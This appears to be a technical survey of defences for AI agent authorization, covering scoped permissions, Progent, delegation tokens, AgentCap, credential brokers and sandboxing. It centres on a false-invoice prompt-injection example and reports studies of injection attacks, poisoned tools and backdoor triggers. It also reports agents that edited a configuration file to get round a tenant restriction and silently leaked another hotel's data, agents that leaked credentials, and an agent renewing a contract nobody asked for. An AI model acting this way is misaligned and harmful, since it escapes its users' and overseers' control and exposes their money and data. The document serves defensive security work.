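MiniScope (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works with the permissions of OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without their password. OAuth calls these permissions scopes, and some contain others. For example, permission to edit a calendar might include permission to read it. MiniScope uses this ordering and an optimisation program to find the lowest-penalty set of scopes that covers a task. But some scopes can't be ranked this way. If an agent could find a document through either a mailbox or a shared drive, neither permission contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026)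 points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether another set could be equally good.

Scopes are also too broad to stop the false invoice. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not its arguments. A service therefore cannot tell a transfer the user wanted from any other that the scope permits.

Progent, which Shi and colleagues first published in 2025, covers arguments as well and has a model write the rules. In the example that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in a to-do email from Alice:

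1. Before the agent reads anything, the model writes a policy from the user's request. The policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow the tools for reading mail and posting messages. This would expand the policy, so Progent requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to limit messages to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it narrows the policy.
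4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow outgoing mail, Progent again requires approval.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, decides whether an update is an expansion. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other update counts as an expansion, so the agent's permissions can never grow without approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

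With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though the test automatically approved every expansion of the policy. The rate was 2.5 percent when the first policy was never updated. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

The solver compares how much two policies allow but doesn't check whether either is right. Suppose the first policy, written before the invoice is read, lets the accounts assistant pay any account. After reading the invoice, a deceived model could propose allowing payments only to the attacker's account. Because this narrows the policy, Progent would apply the change automatically and then block a payment to the real supplier. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires.

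### Whether an early policy escapes the objection

Mellafe Zuvic considers model-written policy circular, because one injection could corrupt both a call and the rule against it. This objection applies directly to Progent's policy updates, which a model writes after reading untrusted results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticised the updates in March for relying on prompt engineering, and proposed that an isolated second model evaluate them. Progent's current text, which *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) dates to May, uses the solver to catch expansions. This stops a corrupted update from silently adding permissions, provided that whoever approves expansions checks them first.

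The argument is weaker against a policy that software fixes before the agent reads any untrusted text, such as TraceGrant's contract or Progent's first policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that also sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions before the agent can see the code repository or any tool output. An instruction in an invoice cannot influence a rule that already exists. This order therefore breaks the circle that Mellafe Zuvic describes, as long as the model that writes the policy has seen only trusted text.

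That condition can be hard to meet. Progent's policy model reads the list of available tools along with the user's request, so a poisoned tool description could reach the model before any invoice does. On Agent Security Bench, where attackers add their own tools, 3.9 percent of attacks still succeeded against Progent. Shi and colleagues found that most of these involved tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools. TraceGrant reduces this risk by accepting only tools from its fixed list, although a tool that was malicious when the company made the list would remain on it. The user's request may also contain hostile text, for instance if the clerk pastes in part of an email. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

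A backdoor in the model could also get around the condition. A phrase in an ordinary request could trigger the model to write a policy that is too broad, without any injected text. Mellafe Zuvic's rule covers this case, but writing the policy early does not.

A model can also make mistakes without any attacker. Two people wrote and checked reference contracts for AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and Liao and colleagues compared TraceGrant's contracts with them. None of the model's contracts allowed more than its reference, and five allowed less. Yet the rent attack succeeded because no rule covered the recipient. Liao and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete reference boundary, which suggests that the people who wrote the references overlooked the same optional argument. ScopeGate would have the same gap if an operator forgot to list an argument, because it compares only the arguments that the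 policy names.

In their study of data-sharing agreements between companies, Lee and Lee instead let an agent draft a policy but not put it into force. Publishing requires an approval that only a trusted service can issue, after a person has reviewed the draft. The agent can still influence what the person approves. Of 90 single edits to a sample agreement, 75 changed what the agreement allowed or required. Six of these changed only the sensitivity category of a data field, not the policy's text, and a program that looked for changes in the text missed all six.

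A company can combine the two approaches by writing the outer limit itself and letting a model narrow it for each task. Progent supports this with fixed rules that take priority over the model's. The company has to express the limit as a prohibition, such as

```
forbid pay_supplier when account is not on the approved list
```

because Progent refers any call that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid to the model's policy. A fixed rule that merely allowed the approved accounts would leave the model free to allow others. With the prohibition in place, a corrupted model could fail to narrow the policy or could block legitimate payments, but it could not add the attacker's account.

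The approved list needs the same protection as the policy. If another agent can update suppliers' bank details from incoming email, an attacker can get a new account onto the list and then send the invoice. ScopeGate would find the account on the list and allow the £4,200 payment. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output covers these lists as well as the rules, so a person or a conventional program would have to enter each new account from a source that no agent can change.

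## Granting authority and passing it on

Even when ScopeGate checks every payment, the payment service receives the company's permanent credential, which works equally well for a payment nobody requested. A company can also limit the credential itself to one kind of action, for one user, for a short time. The service can then refuse a call outside those limits even if the checks in the agent's own software fail.

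### Whose authority the assistant uses

The accounts assistant could reach the payment service in three ways.

| What the assistant presents | Whom the service can identify | What a hijacked assistant could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Its own standing account | The assistant | Anything the account allows, whoever is asking |
| The clerk's login | The clerk | Anything the clerk could pay |
| A grant for today's invoices | The clerk and the assistant | Payments within the grant, until it expires |

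A standing account gives the same payment rights to everyone who can message the assistant. Using the clerk's login avoids that problem, but the payment service can't distinguish the assistant from the clerk and so can't apply stricter rules to it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens every patient record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can process only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using the video. The physician overlooks its standard caveat that it did not use all the available information. This failure can happen without an attacker. If the credential had described the agent's limits, the portal could have asked for a person to review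 the video.

### Naming both the user and the agent

Under OAuth, the user logs in to an authorization server and approves scopes. The server then issues an access token, which the software presents to the service it calls. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. Developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged tend to either let the agent replay the user's token or give the agent a broad static key.

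An extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020, can put both parties in the token. The agent's software sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent, and receives a new one in return. For the accounts assistant, the new token might contain:

```
subject:   the clerk
actor:     the accounts assistant
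audience:  the payment service
scope:     create payments
```

The payment service can now apply the clerk's spending limit, refuse types of payment that the company doesn't let agents make, and record both names. But the standard also permits an exchange called impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. A company that wants to see which actions its agents took has to choose the form that also names the agent as the actor.

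South and colleagues propose to add the user's own signature. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the provider that handles the user's login, as it does on ordinary websites.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it. The user signs it.

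A service that checks all three can confirm that a particular person authorised a particular agent. South and colleagues recommend that the delegation token restrict resources, such as files or accounts, because conventional software can enforce those limits exactly. A limit on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", is much harder to turn into a rule. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a similar extension of the standard login protocol, with fields for an agent's identity and for the chain of delegations behind it.

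None of this prevents the false invoice from being paid, because a hijacked assistant still holds a genuine delegation from the clerk, and its payment to the attacker's account would carry the correct names and signatures.

### One token for one service

Suppose the assistant calls its outside currency converter with a token that the payment service also accepts. The converter's operator could send the same token to the payment service and pay itself. A token should therefore specify the one service it is for, called its audience, and every other service should reject it.

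*Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision, requires this. An application must name the protected MCP server it wants to use in the `resource` field, both when it asks for the user's authorisation and when it collects the token. The MCP server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it, and it may not accept or pass on any other token.

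When a server needs to call another service, it must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). *MCP Authentication*, a guide from Authgear, which sells login software, explains that a server that forwards the original token creates a confused deputy, because the next service can't tell who is really making the request.

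MCP's authorization rules are optional and cover only servers that an application reaches over HTTP. A server running on the same machine usually takes its credentials from the local environment. The protection also depends on the authorization server, since an application must send the `resource` field even to one that ignores it. WorkOS (2026), another login vendor, wrote that both the field and the server's check are still widely omitted.

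Permissions can also grow during a task. The specification advises applications to request only the scopes they need. If a later call needs more, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes. The application should then request a new token that covers those scopes and all those it requested before. This spares the user repeated interruptions, but an agent that works for hours may end up with every permission it ever needed. A hijacked model can start this process by requesting a more powerful tool, and stopping it then depends on whoever approves the wider token.

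### Authority that can only shrink

Under attenuation, the holder of some authority can pass on a narrower form of it but never a wider one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014), a paper on authorisation between cloud services, describes a well-known way to build this into a token.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The payment service keeps a secret key k and issues a token with an identifier and the code

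s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier).

Suppose the company's software receives this token and wants to give the assistant less. It adds two conditions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats, and uses each code as the key for the next:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount at most £5,000")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 10:05").

The assistant receives the identifier, both conditions and s₂. It can add a condition by computing s₃ from s₂ and pass the result to another agent. But it can't remove the expiry time, because that would require s₁, and HMAC can't be reversed to recover s₁ from s₂. The payment service has k, so it can recompute the whole chain, compare the last code and check each condition.

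The company's software can narrow the token without contacting the payment service, so it is practical to narrow it for every task. The software has to do this before the token reaches anything exposed to hostile text. If the assistant received s₀ and was expected to restrict itself, an attacker could use s₀ directly.

### A grant for a single payment

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies attenuated tokens to individual tool calls. The agent has no standing permission to use any tool. When the model proposes a call, a wrapper around the MCP tools submits it to a policy engine, which either denies it or signs a token for it. A separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. The model runs outside the wrapper, the policy engine and the gateway.

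Each token contains 13 fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | Agent, session |
| What it permits | Action, resource, declared purpose |
| How much and how long | Number of calls, time of issue, expiry |
| Conditions when issued | Trust score, permissions required first, permissions that must not be combined with it |
| Later investigation | Token identifier, reference to an audit record |

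The operator writes the policy. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policy for a banking assistant, the entry for payments amounts to this:

```
send_money
  purpose:              pay_bill or send_payment
  trust score:          at least 0.8
  required first:       get_balance
  lifetime:             30 seconds
  number of calls:      1
  protected argument:   recipient
```

The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

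1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent for earlier behaviour.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Each protected argument has support from trusted context, such as the user's request or a field that the operator has marked as trusted.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the model declares for the call.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds the permissions that the policy requires first, in the same session.
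7. The new permission would not create a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

For the false invoice, the model proposes to pay £4,200 to the new account and gives `pay_bill` as the purpose. The third condition fails because the account number appears only in the supplier's email, which the policy marks as untrusted. The policy engine issues no token, so the payment never reaches the bank.

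If the model instead uses the account number from the ledger, and the operator has marked that field as trusted, the assistant receives a token valid for 30 seconds. The gateway verifies the token's signature, expiry time and remaining number of calls. It also checks that nobody has revoked the token, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the action and resource match the token. The assistant pays once and needs a new token for the next invoice.

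None of the 13 fields in AgentCap's token holds the recipient's account number. The policy engine checks that number when it issues the token, and the wrapper must then forward the same number. AgentCap's threat model assumes that it will. TraceGrant's permit is stricter because it covers one call with exactly the arguments that the software checked.

An attacker who cannot steal any money could still use the trust score to stop the company's payments with one email. The score starts at 0.8. A normal outcome raises a score of t to t + 0.01(1 − t), while a denial or another anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. The false invoice would therefore reduce the assistant's score to 0.56, which is too low for any payment, and getting back to 0.8 would take 79 normal outcomes. If the assistant went straight on to two honest invoices, AgentCap would deny both payments. Those denials would lower the score to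 0.27, below the threshold of 0.3 where the policy revokes all of the assistant's permissions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings of the trust rules and found no legitimate request blocked, but each trial included only one such request.

### Passing a grant to another agent

A supervisor agent may want to hand part of its work to a worker. AgentCap lets it sign a new token for the worker under fixed rules. If the supervisor's token permits action a on resource r, with b calls, expiry time e and d further levels of delegation, the worker's token must satisfy

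a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Suppose the supervisor may make three ledger lookups and pass the grant down through two levels. The table shows how AgentCap would treat four requests, assuming the policy lets these agent types delegate to one another.

| Request | Calls | Remaining depth | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Supervisor to worker | 2 | 1 | Accepted |
| Supervisor to worker | 4 | 1 | Refused, because the supervisor has only 3 calls |
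| Worker to helper | 2 | 1 | Refused, because the depth has not decreased |
| Worker to helper | 1 | 0 | Accepted, and the helper can delegate no further |

When the helper makes its call, the gateway works back through the chain of tokens. For each one, it checks the signature, compares the limits with those of the parent token, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token. The last token it reaches must carry the policy engine's signature. Each token names its agent and session, so another agent that obtains a copy can't use it. A plain macaroon works for anyone who holds it, unless a caveat restricts who can use it.

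The inequalities compare each token only with its parent. If the supervisor gave two workers two calls each, both tokens would satisfy the rules, but the workers could make four calls in total. To keep the total at the supervisor's limit of three, the gateway would also have to count every worker's call against that limit. The rules also require the action and resource to stay the same at every level, so a supervisor that may read the whole ledger can't restrict a worker to one supplier's entry. A macaroon would allow this with an extra caveat.

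AgentCap's delegation chains work within one session and under one company's policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run agents and servers to future work. More broadly, *AI Identity* finds that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who started the chain.

### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on every attacked instance in AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The first two columns of figures give the attack success rate in percent. The last gives the drop, in percentage points, in the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

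| Benchmark and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 | 5.09 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 | 0.00 | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 | 8.63 | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 | 0.00 | 5.9 |

The losses on InjecAgent are rough estimates because they come from only 51 tasks, so a loss of 11.7 points is about six tasks. The researchers made these tasks themselves because the benchmark has none without attacks.

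Progent, which was also tested, uses policies that a model writes for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68.04 percent of tasks without an attack and 59.64 percent under attack, compared with 78.35 and 74.88 percent for AgentCap. Attacks also succeeded less often against AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

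This comparison favours AgentCap because people wrote its policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one for each AgentDojo setting from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the users' tasks, and did not change them during testing. The policies contain no rules against particular attack texts. But the researchers knew which tasks to expect, unlike a company writing a policy for a general assistant. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's own list of which tool each task legitimately needs, which gave them much of the answer in advance.

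Each result comes from a single run, so the variation in rates between runs is unknown. The attacks came from the benchmarks, and nobody adapted them to AgentCap as Liao and colleagues did for TraceGrant.

In smaller tests of its separate parts, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in another session. In another scenario, it blocked all three malicious calls. A simpler system that limited only a token's lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before reaching its call limit, so short-lived tokens offer little protection if the agent can use them for anything. Each AgentCap check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds.

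### When customers share a database

A business that serves many customers from one database has to keep each customer's records separate. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, study this problem in a hotel management system run by Fandaqah, where most of them work. In the usual design, a tool takes the hotel's identifier as an argument, and the server checks whether the user may see that hotel. This is safe when a conventional program fills in the identifier, but if a model fills it in, an attacker who controls the model can name any hotel the user may see and still pass the check.

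Baig and colleagues remove the argument that specifies the hotels. The server instead derives them from the user's signed token and restricts every database query to those hotels. The model can still request reservations, but it cannot choose which hotels they come from.

They tested the idea in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user had access to three hotels and was working on one. In some trials, the agent also received an ordinary-sounding request to fetch another hotel's figures for a comparison. The table covers the trials that included this request.

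| Design of the tool | Trials | Trials that disclosed another hotel's data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hotel named in an argument | 41 | 26 |
| Hotel named in an argument, with an instruction to read no other hotel | 33 | 0 |
| No argument for the hotel | 56 | 12 |

With the ordinary design, the server answered all 26 attempts. The other 15 trials used three versions of GPT-5.6, which never tried.

The instruction worked in all 33 trials, but the evidence for it is narrow. Fifteen trials used the same GPT-5.6 models, which had not needed the instruction. The other 18 used Claude, which had disclosed the data every time without it. Baig and colleagues did not test the instruction with this request on the older GPT model or on Gemini.

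When the tool had no hotel argument, the server never accepted a request for another hotel. The 12 disclosures came from agents that bypassed the tool. The test kept the user's hotel in an ordinary file, which these agents could change from a command line. Seven edited the file and five wrote a new one, and the server then gave them the other hotel's data. None told the user. Eleven of the 12 trials used Gemini. Fandaqah's real system keeps this information in a signed token, and its server rejected tokens that the researchers had altered to allow wider access without a valid signature.

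The server must also restrict every table that a query uses. Fandaqah's hotels share a guest registry, and in the worst case the researchers found, 15.72 percent of one table's rows referred to another hotel's record. A query that restricted only the bookings would have returned those guests' names and contact details.

Baig and colleagues' guarantee limits a hijacked agent to what its user may see. The agent cannot reach other operators' hotels, but an operator with three hotels has a token for all three. The comparison request in the experiment was for one of the user's own hotels, so Fandaqah's rule would permit it. To prevent that disclosure, the company would have to give the agent a token for only the hotel it is working on.

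### What a valid grant still allows

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao sort the attacks that succeeded against AgentCap into three groups. Some aimed only to change the agent's written reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, and the rest placed a value in a field that the policy had not marked as untrusted.

The payment grant protects the recipient but not the amount, so an inflated invoice would still go through. Protecting the amount in the same way would also block legitimate payments, as SPA's single trust requirement does. AgentCap's policy language cannot set a maximum. ScopeGate's £5,000 ceiling would limit the loss, so a company might well want both kinds of check.

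Checking the declared purpose adds little protection against a hijacked model because, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge, the model itself supplies that purpose. It can label a payment to a thief `pay_bill`. The check can stop the agent from using a tool for a purpose that the policy doesn't list, but only if the model declares that purpose truthfully.

These gaps were still present when GPT-5.4 was tested, because each benchmark used the same policies for both models. Attacks on GPT-4o had succeeded through the unprotected arguments and unmarked fields. GPT-5.4's attack success rate was zero evidently because it did not make the calls that would have exploited them. The 5.09 percent measured with GPT-4o is therefore more useful to a company that assumes an attacker controls the model.

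## Keeping credentials and network access out of the agent's reach

AgentCap's gateway controls whether a payment call may reach its tool, but the tool still has to send the payment service a key. An attacker could copy that key and use it from another machine, or steer the agent into making a harmful request with it, as the false invoice did. Shutting down the agent ends misuse through the agent, but a stolen key may keep working long afterward.

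Most protections for credentials address theft and do little about misuse.

| Defence | Against a thief with a copy | Against an attacker who steers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | The agent has no key to copy | Adds the key to any request its policy allows |
| Short lifetime | The copy soon expires | The agent receives a new token while it runs |
| Token bound to a key | The copy fails without the key | The agent's software can still use the key |
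| Limits on outbound connections | The copy is harder to send out | Blocks only requests to unlisted destinations |
| Checks on a call's arguments | The thief bypasses them | Can deny the harmful request |

### Where agents come across secrets

A credential can reach the model through many ordinary parts of a computer:

- **Configuration files.** OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, sometimes stores secrets in an unencrypted configuration file. The agent can read that file, as Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, point out.
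- **Instruction files.** Coding agents read a project's instructions at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* reports working keys in such files, and in more than eight out of ten cases a person had typed the key in.
- **Environment variables.** These are named values that the operating system hands to a program when it starts, and developers often use them for passwords and keys.
- **Tool output.** A command that displays a settings file puts every password in it into the conversation, which the application then sends to the model's provider.
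- **Chat messages.** OpenClaw asked one tester for a login through a Telegram bot, where messages are not end-to-end encrypted.
- **Browser sessions.** After a login, the browser keeps a cookie that proves who the user is. Anyone with a copy of the cookie may be able to skip the login.
- **Cloud metadata services.** A rented cloud machine can usually request temporary credentials from a special internal address. Code that an agent runs on the machine can often make the same request, even if nobody ever stored a secret there.

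Attackers already know to look in these places. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, analysed malware that searches for more than 80 environment variables and 130 file paths and was built to persist through sessions with AI coding agents.

### Two cases from 2026

Kirk and Daly, who work at Okta, ran OpenClaw with several models and tried to get secrets out of it. Okta sells software for managing logins, and its article on OpenClaw also promotes its product for controlling agents.

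The worst result involved no attack. An agent asked to fill in an enquiry form on an invented pie shop's website put its entire store of credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token, into the email address field. The agent was running dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream models.

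Anthropic's models were more careful but also disclosed secrets. In one test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apple's password store, Keychain, gave little protection because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for some items, which let the agent open them without asking anyone. The agent retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to the attacker over Telegram.

In another test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that showing a login token in the chat would be unsafe and displayed the token in a window on the user's computer instead. After a restart cleared the conversation, the agent sent the attacker a screenshot that included the token. This test assumed that the agent had full access to the computer and that the attacker had already taken over the user's Telegram account, so the attacker could give the agent orders as its user. The sender of a false invoice has much less control.

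One agent disclosed a token for a test Gmail account and then immediately warned that the token was no longer safe. Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so their tests show what can happen but not how often. Their main recommendation, not to give agents secrets, doesn't depend on the rates, because "[a]gents can't expose secrets they were never given."

NordLayer, a network security company, observed the second case through its product AI Scout. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* relays the company's account without naming the affected business or the assistant, so outsiders can't check the details.

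According to that account, an engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing an access token for GitLab, a service that stores code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

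The file was missing from a fresh copy of the project. The assistant then retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It noticed the problem, wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and advised replacing them.

TechRadar reports no theft or misuse of these passwords, and no attacker was involved. But the assistant needed only one token, and the people who set up the project had stored it with several others. If a proposed change had contained an injected instruction, the attacker would have found all the tokens in the conversation.

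### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a trusted program that holds the credentials and adds them to approved requests, so that the agent never sees them. OpenSSH's monitor does something similar when it signs data for its exposed child process without revealing the secret key. For the accounts assistant, a payment through a broker could work as follows:

1. The model requests a payment, giving an account number and an amount. The request contains no key.
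2. The agent's software forwards the request to the broker, along with proof of which agent is running and which task it is working on.
3. The broker checks that proof and compares the request with its policy. The policy specifies which credentials the task may use, with which service and for which operations.
4. If the policy allows the request, the broker adds the payment key and sends the request to the payment service.
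5. The broker removes any credentials from the service's reply, such as a session cookie or a token repeated in an error message.
6. The agent's software adds the cleaned reply to the conversation, and the model continues.

The messages might look like this:

```
agent to broker:     pay 12345678, £4,200
broker to service:   pay 12345678, £4,200, key = (secret)
service to broker:   paid, reference 7731, session = (secret)
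broker to agent:     paid, reference 7731
```

In step 4, the broker must take the service's address from its own settings. If the model could supply the address, a hijacked agent could have the broker send the key to an attacker's server. The broker must also not forward the key if the service redirects the request elsewhere.

The agent must not be able to read the broker's memory or change its policy. In Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, agents got around a restriction by editing the file that specified their user's hotel. A broker whose policy is stored in a file the agent can edit has the same weakness. Running the broker on a separate machine, or at least under a separate user account, avoids this.

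Some simpler arrangements hide the secret from the model but not from the code the agent runs. *TrapDoor*, an article by the security vendor Prismor, describes an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code. The model writes a placeholder in its command, the add-on substitutes the real secret just before the command runs, and a filter replaces the secret with the placeholder in the output. Prismor found no leaks in a test of normal use. However, a hijacked model could still write a command that sends the secret elsewhere, or one that prints it in an altered form that a filter looking for the exact text would miss.

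Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* advises companies to inject secrets into an agent's environment when the agent starts, instead of keeping them in plaintext files. This removes the secrets from the disk, but any command that can read the environment can still read them.

A broker also collects many valuable keys in one place. The Hacker News' *Amazon Uncovers AI Agent Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify, and Other Apps* (2026) describes automated attackers that searched for internet-facing applications where companies store the keys to their AI services. Amazon's security team recorded the activity with decoy servers but could not verify the thefts the attackers' agents claimed. The attackers' notes listed default administrator passwords and unfinished installations, so a company that installs a broker carelessly may make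 theft easier.

### An approved request can still be harmful

Suppose the broker's policy lets the accounts assistant make payments of up to £5,000. The assistant reads the false invoice and requests a payment of £4,200 to the attacker's account. The broker authenticates the assistant, checks that its task includes payments, adds the key and sends the request. The attacker can therefore receive the money without ever seeing the key.

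A rule for the account number, like the one in ScopeGate, would stop this payment. The broker is a good place for such a rule because the agent can reach the payment service with a valid key only through the broker. But even exact rules for each argument can allow an action that nobody wanted.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, gives an example without an attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. The guide recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

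A broker doesn't protect ordinary data. If the assistant may read the ledger, the broker uses the ledger's password and returns the entries. Even with credentials removed, the reply still contains the suppliers' names, account numbers and balances, and a hijacked model can try to send these out through any tool it has.

### Ten minutes or ninety days

Some secrets will leak despite a broker, for example when a service repeats one in an unexpected form. The damage then depends partly on how long the secret remains valid. OpenAI recommends giving agents short-lived credentials for a particular task and service instead of permanent keys and passwords.

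The table compares two tokens that have the same permissions and that nobody revokes early. One is valid for ten minutes and the other for ninety days.

| | Ten-minute token | Ninety-day token |
|---|---:|---:|
| Longest time a thief could use it | 10 minutes | 129,600 minutes |
| Average time left if stolen at a random moment | 5 minutes | 45 days |
| Time left three weeks after issue | None | 69 days |
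| Tokens needed for an eight-hour working day | 48 | 1 |

The third row corresponds to the NordLayer case. A ninety-day token issued on the day of the first session would have kept working for 69 days after the last one. A ten-minute token issued in any session would have expired long before anyone reviewed the sessions.

Early revocation reduces the difference, but companies are often slow to revoke. Sonar cites a 2025 Verizon report in which the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public code repository was 94 days. At that speed, a thief could use a 90-day token leaked on its first day until it expired.

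A thief who made one payment of £5,000 per second could take £3 million before a ten-minute token expired, if the payment service allowed it. Tokens therefore need a limit on the number or total value of calls as well as a short lifetime. AgentCap's payment token, for example, allows one call and expires after 30 seconds.

The agent also needs a way to get new tokens, and the credential it uses for this may last much longer. Under OAuth, an application can hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. One of Kirk and Daly's agents gave away a refresh token. If the agent can read its refresh token, a thief can copy it and renew access as often as the agent can, so the broker should hold the token instead.

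OpenAI's guide also recommends workload identity federation where a service supports it. The platform running the agent confirms the agent's identity to the service, which then issues a temporary credential, so the company doesn't have to store a permanent secret with the agent. A hijacked agent might still be able to request a credential through the platform, which is another reason to have the broker handle those requests.

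Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. As OpenAI explains, ending a task might leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work that has already begun. A broker can stop issuing tokens immediately, but those already issued remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. If tokens last ten minutes, they will all expire within ten minutes after the broker stops issuing them, even if the service never checks for revocation.

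### Tokens that work only with a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The alternative is to bind the token to a cryptographic key. The client has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which others can use to check its signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a standard for this in 2023 called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". It works in four steps:

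1. When the client asks for a token, it signs the request with its private key and includes the public key.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each request to the service, the client signs a short message containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the public key matches the fingerprint in the token.

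A thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature. An older standard from 2020 gets a similar result by tying the token to the certificate the client uses for its encrypted connection.

This protects against theft only if the thief can't also copy the private key. An agent that can read the token can probably also read a key stored in a file next to it. The company can instead keep the key in the broker or in a security chip, which signs messages but doesn't let any software export the key.

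A hijacked agent that is allowed to ask the chip for signatures can still misuse the token on that machine. It might also collect signatures dated in the future and send them and the token to an attacker. A service can prevent the use of signatures made in advance by requiring each one to include a number the service has just supplied.

DPoP's signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, so if the account number and amount are in the body, a valid signature isn't evidence that anyone approved them. TraceGrant's permits cover the exact arguments but don't prevent a thief from copying the payment service's own credential, so a company could use both.

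### Isolating files, processes and the network

A credential broker provides little protection if the agent can find the same key in a file. The company also has to control what the agent's code can reach, usually by running it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine.

File isolation gives the agent only the files its task requires, just as OpenSSH's exposed process had access only to an empty directory. Process isolation prevents the agent's code from accessing other programs' memory and environment variables. Network isolation controls which addresses the code can contact and should normally block the cloud metadata service.

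These restrictions depend on one another. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* explains that its agents run on a developer's own computer without a container, a common type of sandbox. GitLab limits the agents' built-in file operations to the project and excludes files that match the project's ignore list, which often covers files containing secrets. But the agents can also run shell commands, which can access every file, including the excluded ones.

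Those agents can also read every environment variable in the developer's session except three, which hold tokens for GitLab's own services. They can read the company's payment key, for example, if it is in any other variable. A developer who relies only on the file restriction could easily miss this.

OpenAI's guide warns that the harness doesn't provide isolation by itself, so a company using it must get isolation from the environment where it runs. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Sandbox security*, recommends running agents' code in isolated machines, such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. It also advises allowing outbound traffic only to approved destinations.

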